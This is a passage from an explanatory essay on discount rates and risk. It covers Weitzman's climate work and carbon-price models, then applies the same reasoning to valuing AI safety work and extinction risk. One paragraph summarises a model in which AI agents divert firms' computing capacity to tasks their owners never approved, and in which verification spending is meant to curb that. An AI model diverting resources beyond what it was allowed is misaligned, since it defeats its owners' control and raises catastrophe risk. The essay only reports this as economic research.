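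Weitzman did not believe in an infinite SCC. In the later paper he called it "an absurd result", since no society would pay an unlimited amount to avoid one ton of carbon dioxide, and he listed several things that could be wrong:

- The tail may not be fat in the exact sense that the theorem requires.
- The utility function may not apply near zero consumption, where it assigns unlimited harm.
- Worse disasters may lie further in the future, so that discounting offsets their severity.
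- Expected utility may be the wrong tool for such extreme cases.

Ignoring disasters beyond some severity also gives a finite answer, but with a fat tail, the SCC then depends heavily on the cutoff. In 2009, Weitzman instead capped the loss using the consumption people would give up to reduce the risk of civilization ending, a figure like the value of a statistical life. The answer then depends on that figure. He ended up treating the theorem as a warning against ignoring the tail, which seems about right, since it cannot supply a number for the SCC.

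The model also doesn't support a low discount rate for abatement, because abatement in it is tail-exposed by Weitzman's 2012 definition. In the example with η = 2 and disaster consumption of 0.01, the possibility of disaster makes a safe dollar about 101 times as valuable, because it would still pay out in full when people are desperate. An expected dollar from abatement becomes only about twice as valuable. The possibility of disaster therefore doubles the SCC but also pushes abatement's discount rate far above the risk-free rate. The gap would be narrower if each ton abated did more good in a climate disaster than in normal times, but Weitzman's two-state model leaves that out.

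### Carbon prices that include risk

Later models put risk directly into the carbon price, and their results depend on which risks they include. *Declining CO2 price paths* (Daniel, Litterman and Wagner, 2019) assumes that the economy would grow at a steady 1.5% a year apart from climate damage and the cost of climate policy. Climate damage is the only uncertainty, so the model assumes from the start that cutting emissions acts as insurance. It includes tipping points, which permanently reduce consumption once crossed.

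The standard utility function uses a single parameter, η, for both aversion to risk and reluctance to sacrifice now for a richer future. Raising η therefore makes people fear disaster more but also care less about the future in general. Daniel and colleagues used preferences that separate these two attitudes. With those preferences, raising risk aversion to levels that fit financial markets increases today's carbon price, whereas with the standard function it drives the price close to zero.

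Their carbon price starts high, typically rises briefly and then declines as people learn how bad the damage is and clean technology gets cheaper. In most earlier models, the price starts low and climbs. Because their price starts high, delay is expensive: waiting five years to price carbon costs the equivalent of 11% of consumption in each of those years, and waiting ten years costs 23%. The starting price depends heavily on the assumed tipping points, which they linked to a temperature of 6°C, a choice they conceded might be "at worst arbitrary".

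*The Climate Risk Premium* (Lemoine 2021) includes uncertainty about economic growth as well as about warming and damage. Under conventional preferences, each of these uncertainties raises the social cost of carbon. Together they raise it by more than 20% when one counts damage over 200 years, and most of the increase comes from uncertainty about damage.

The working paper, Lemoine (2015), which in its 2016 draft also included random weather and put the increase at 35%, from $222 to $300 a ton, separates three effects:

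1. An uncertain future makes people want to save more, and cutting emissions is a way of saving. This raises the SCC.
2. Damage scales with consumption, so cuts pay more when people are rich. This lowers the SCC, but by less than the first effect raises it if η is above 1.
3. Cuts may also protect growth more in some futures than in others. If warming or its damage is worse than expected, they do the most good when people are already poor, which raises the SCC.

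The second effect is the positive beta that the growth account describes. Lemoine agrees that this effect makes abatement riskier, but finds that uncertainty as a whole still makes it more valuable. The risks also reinforce each other. Their separate effects add up to an increase of $34 a ton, less than half of the full $78.

Lemoine also disputed part of the growth account. A richer world emits more carbon dioxide, but each additional ton traps less heat when the air already holds a lot of it, so avoiding a ton prevents less warming in a rich, high-emission future. In Lemoine's main model, warming slows the growth of consumption. If warming instead reduces the level of consumption, as in DICE, the greater damage from each extra degree at higher temperatures can outweigh the smaller reduction in warming and restore a positive link between growth and the benefits of abatement.

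These models treat the economy as a single sector. *Structural Change and the Climate Risk Premium during the Green Transition* (Zhou and van der Ploeg, 2024) divides it into a carbon-intensive sector and a green one, each with its own productivity shocks, so the climate beta changes as the green sector grows. From about 2050 to 2150, when the economy is spread across both sectors, decarbonization makes total consumption less volatile and so provides some insurance. This insurance comes from diversification and would exist even if climate damage were perfectly predictable.

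## Valuing work to prevent an AI catastrophe

Weitzman wrote that climate change might bring "really bad states that we would like to insure against". An AI disaster could be another such state. The analogy has four steps:

1. An AI disaster would make people much poorer.
2. Safety work done today would pay off in that disaster.
3. An extra dollar matters more to people when they are poorer.
4. The benefits of safety work therefore deserve a low or even negative discount rate.

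Applying Weitzman's formula to AI extends his work, since nobody appears to have done it before. The analogy also allows a discount rate below the risk-free rate, which the formula never gives. It is far from certain that an AI disaster would leave people alive but poor, or that safety work would pay off mainly in poor worlds.

### A disaster that people survive

In an example with purely illustrative numbers, consumption is 1 today. In 20 years it will be 4 if AI brings a boom, 1.5 if things go normally and 0.25 after a disaster. With η = 2 and no pure time preference, an extra dollar in 20 years is worth 1/16 as much as one today in the boom, 0.44 times as much in the normal outcome and 16 times as much in the disaster.

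Each expected unit of a small benefit that arrives only in the disaster, such as food from an emergency store, is worth 16 units today, which implies a discount rate of −ln(16)/20, or about −14% a year. For a small benefit that arrives only in the boom, the rate is about +14%. The chance of each outcome doesn't affect these rates, because the expected benefit already includes it.

Most safety work, however, aims to stop the disaster from happening. It resembles a sprinkler more than a fire insurance policy. The pricing rule can't value this directly, because it applies only to small changes in consumption. For someone whose consumption goes from 0.25 to 1.5, the first extra dollar is worth 16 and the last only 0.44. We therefore have to compare total well-being in the two outcomes. With η = 2, well-being is U(C) = −1/C plus a constant. If safety work lowers the chance of disaster by Δp, its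 value today is

Δp × [U(1.5) − U(0.25)] = 3.33 × Δp

The expected gain in consumption is 1.25 × Δp, so each expected unit is worth 2.67, and the implied rate is about −5%.

| What the work does | Value today per expected unit | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a little consumption in the disaster | 16 | −14% |
| Turns a disaster into the normal outcome | 2.67 | −5% |
| Turns a disaster into a boom | 1 | 0% |
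| Turns the normal outcome into a boom | 0.17 | 9% |
| Adds a little consumption in the boom | 0.06 | 14% |

Work that turns a disaster into a boom has a higher discount rate than work that turns it into the normal outcome, but it is also worth more in total (3.75 × Δp). A higher discount rate can accompany a higher value, as it can with emissions cuts.

In this example, the rate is negative only if the disaster pushes consumption below two thirds of today's level. If the disaster left consumption at 0.75, half the normal level, the rate for preventing it would be +0.6%. The rate also depends on η. With η = 1, turning the original disaster into the normal outcome gives a rate of only −1.8%.

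### When safety work protects a richer world

More capable AI could make the world both richer and more dangerous. If the main uncertainty is how capable AI will become, safety work will be worth most in worlds that would otherwise be rich, and its beta may be positive. Emissions cuts have a positive beta for the same reason when economic growth drives warming. In the example, the discount rate for preventing an accident that would lower consumption in the boom from 4 to 3.6 is about 13%.

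Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an AI catastrophe. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to tasks their owners never approved. The more they divert, the higher the chance of an event that destroys a fixed share of the economy's output. Because the loss is a share of output, avoiding it saves more when output is high.

Pinter also found that spending more on verification, which reduces the agents' incentive to divert capacity, doesn't always make people better off. When all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the reduction in diversion. Moving some spending from AI capacity to verification can still help. The second step of the analogy therefore needs evidence that a particular kind of safety work is effective.

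Economists in the climate debate could at least estimate a beta from two centuries of productivity data, whereas an estimate for AI safety would rest almost entirely on assumptions about a disaster with no precedent.

### Extinction leaves nobody to insure

Extinction should not be treated as the extreme case of poverty, with consumption at zero and marginal utility at infinity, because nobody would be left to value an extra dollar. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, instead adds a survival term to the usual sum of discounted well-being. The term is 1 while humanity survives and 0 forever afterward, so extinction removes all later well-being from the sum, whereas an ordinary disaster lowers consumption only for a time.

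If safety work lowers the chance of extinction at date t by Δp, its value today is

Δp × exp(−ρt) × V / U'(C₀)

where V is the well-being that people could expect from date t onward if they survived. The hedge premium has disappeared, and what matters is how much survival is worth.

To value prevention, we need to know how much better it is to be alive than dead, which the insurance argument doesn't require. That depends on the constant term in U(C). Changing this constant doesn't affect marginal utility, so it changes none of the rates in the table. Economists usually infer the constant from the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. If people would pay $10,000 each to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

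### The two risks move interest rates in opposite directions

Suppose the boom in the example has a 30% chance and the normal outcome 70%. A safe 20-year bond would then pay about 5.5% a year. If we move five percentage points of probability from the normal outcome to the disaster, the rate falls to −0.5%, because people want savings for a time when they may be desperate. If those five points go to extinction instead, the rate rises to 5.9%, because nobody would be alive to collect the money.

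Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used this kind of reasoning to infer AI forecasts from bond markets. People save less if they expect to become much richer or to die soon, so either expectation should raise real interest rates. Their data from inflation-linked bonds and from inflation forecasts in 89 countries confirmed that expectations of faster growth go with higher long-term rates. But they defined unaligned AI as AI that causes extinction, which leaves out disasters that people survive. Low rates could therefore mean that investors don't expect powerful AI soon, or that they do and want insurance against such disasters.

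Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly brings new goods that nobody can buy today, for example, people might save more to afford them. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models the case where a household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labor it controls. Households then compete for wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates in the model reach 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

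Extinction risk also makes financial hedges less valuable. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) studies AI shares as insurance against a sudden advance in AI that leaves the typical household poorer. (AI agents wrote the paper, except for the preface and most of one appendix, which Chen wrote.) With a 1% yearly chance of such an advance and no risk of extinction, AI shares would trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If a fifth of these advances caused extinction, the ratios would fall to 20.5 and 12.0. The gap narrows because a hedge is useless to people who don't survive. The agents set consumption after extinction to zero, though Chen notes in the preface that leaving it undefined would be cleaner.

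### How much is survival worth?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculated that a person who values their life at $10 million would pay $100,000, more than a year of US output per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death. Jones concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most scenarios, even when giving no weight to future generations.

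In the model, people divide their income y between consumption and safety spending x. They choose x to maximize

U(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] × D × V

where δ(x) is a one-time risk of extinction at the end of the period, D is the discount factor and V is the value of the life that remains. Spending lowers δ(x), with diminishing returns, toward a floor that no amount of money can remove. Jones's draft of March 2025 gives these baseline inputs:

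| Input | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no safety spending | 1% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% |
| Share of this removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | 50% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million |
| Time until the risk arrives | 10 years |
| η | 2 |
| Pure time preference | about 1% a year |

In the draft, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if the risk is 2%. When Jones drew the main inputs at random ten million times, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, though it was zero in a third of the draws.

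These figures look too high, because the draft's equation seems to count a decade of lower consumption as though it lasted one year. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model, it lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Counting all ten years makes optimal spending zero at the baseline, and the initial risk has to exceed about 2.4% before any spending is worthwhile. With a 10% risk, the corrected equation gives optimal spending of 15.8% of GDP.

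The case for some safety spending still holds after this correction, because the first projects may be far more effective than assumed in the baseline. A program that costs 1% of one year's GDP, or $850 per person, is worth its cost if it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.0085 percentage points, which is less than 1 in 10,000. Finding out whether any particular program can do that requires empirical evidence from outside the model.

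Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised other objections in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* He pointed out that the risk from AI is more speculative than the risk from Covid-19, which Jones used as a comparison, and that it is less clear what the money would buy. Surveys of AI researchers may give biased estimates of the risk, partly because of how they frame the questions. Most safety proposals also affect how fast AI develops, so a society can't choose its safety spending separately from the pace of development. In the model, people decide once, but in reality they would learn about the danger over time.

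Lashkari also asked whether people should plan for the worst plausible probabilities when they don't know the true ones. Doing so would call for more spending if they are unsure how large the risk is, because the worst case is a high risk. If they are unsure whether safety work does any good, it would call for spending nothing, because the worst case is that the work does no good.

Lashkari also argued that some AI catastrophes might not kill anyone. Mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power could leave billions of people alive but poor, and the insurance argument could then apply.

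### What people would give up

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asked what a planner would sacrifice to make AI safe. If AI will raise growth to 30% a year but carries a 10% chance of immediate extinction, a planner with η = 1 and 3% time preference would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove the risk. At 30% growth, that sacrifice puts people only about seven years behind where they would have been.

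They also calculated the largest immediate risk of extinction that a planner would accept in exchange for growth of 30% instead of 1.75%. It is 45% if η = 1, 0.28% if η = 1.5 and about 0.001% if η = 2. When η is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, so even enormous wealth adds little to a life that is already good.

The result also depends on the level of consumption below which life is not worth living. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level, which is the ratio one would get by measuring consumption in dollars and setting the level at $1 a year. If it were about $1,000 a year, the acceptable risk at η = 1.5 would be about 9% instead of 0.28%. The planner's willingness to pay at η = 1 would change less, falling from 87.5% to 75%.

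### Does a higher risk weaken the case for reducing it?

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argued in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who recognize a risk of extinction become more impatient and so invest less in preventing it. In their model, parents care about their descendants, and births replace the people who die. With a constant population, the family's discount rate depends on the risk that everyone dies but not on the risk of individual death. If M is the yearly chance of extinction, the discount factor for one year is 1 − M.

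The risks that safety work leaves in place weaken the case for it, because they reduce the value of surviving this year. Suppose that well-being is the same every year and that, from next year on, humanity faces a yearly risk M that the work doesn't remove. Surviving this year is then worth about 1/M years of well-being, which is 1,000 years if M is 0.1% but only 100 years if M is 1%. Removing a one-time 1% risk now is therefore worth 10 years of well-being in the first case and 1 year in the second.

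The danger that safety work removes has the opposite effect, since removing a one-time risk of 2% is worth twice as much as removing one of 1%. Permanently lowering M from 1% to 0.5% raises humanity's expected future from 100 to 200 years. Growiec and Prettner made an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk itself, which is the main purpose of safety work. Their paradox applies better to ordinary long-term investments, such as railways, and to safety research that may come too late.

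For the same reason, a market interest rate that is high because investors fear extinction is a poor guide to the value of preventing it.

### Over ten years, the discount rate matters little

Growiec and Prettner list forecasts of when AI will be able to do all economically valuable work better than people. The forecasts range from 2027 to 2047 and include a median of 2032 on the forecasting site Metaculus in April 2026.

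At these horizons, the choice between ordinary discount rates has a modest effect. Over 10 years, a benefit discounted at 1% is worth 1.8 times as much as one discounted at 7%. If γ = 1/2, Weitzman's falling rates add less than 5% over the same period to the value given by a constant 4%. Over 20 years they add about 19%, and over a century they multiply the value tenfold. Uncertainty about the size of the risk, or about whether safety work reduces it, can easily matter more.

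A yearly rate is also an awkward way to describe insurance against a sudden disaster. The −14% in the example comes from spreading a factor of 16 over 20 years. If the same disaster came after 10 years, the rate would be −28%, though people would be no poorer and a dollar would be worth no more to them.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, the rate of time preference affects willingness to pay much more when extinction is distant than when it is immediate. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would pay 87.5% of consumption at a 3% rate and 81% at a 5% rate. To prevent certain extinction in 100 years, the planner would pay 92% at a 3% rate but only 27% at a 5% rate.

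Action may be justified even without counting distant benefits. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley counted only benefits to people alive today. Using published risk estimates, they estimated that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next decade. They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more prevention than governments pay for. They objected to arguments based on future generations because they thought such arguments would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk.

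Once future generations count, discounting becomes decisive again. If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1% and well-being stays constant, humanity's expected future is worth 1,000 years of well-being with no pure time preference, about 91 years with time preference of 1% a year, and about 32 years with 3%. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh noted that at 5% a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives 500 years from now. Weitzman's formula can't settle which rate to use, because it takes its rates from markets in which future generations don't trade.
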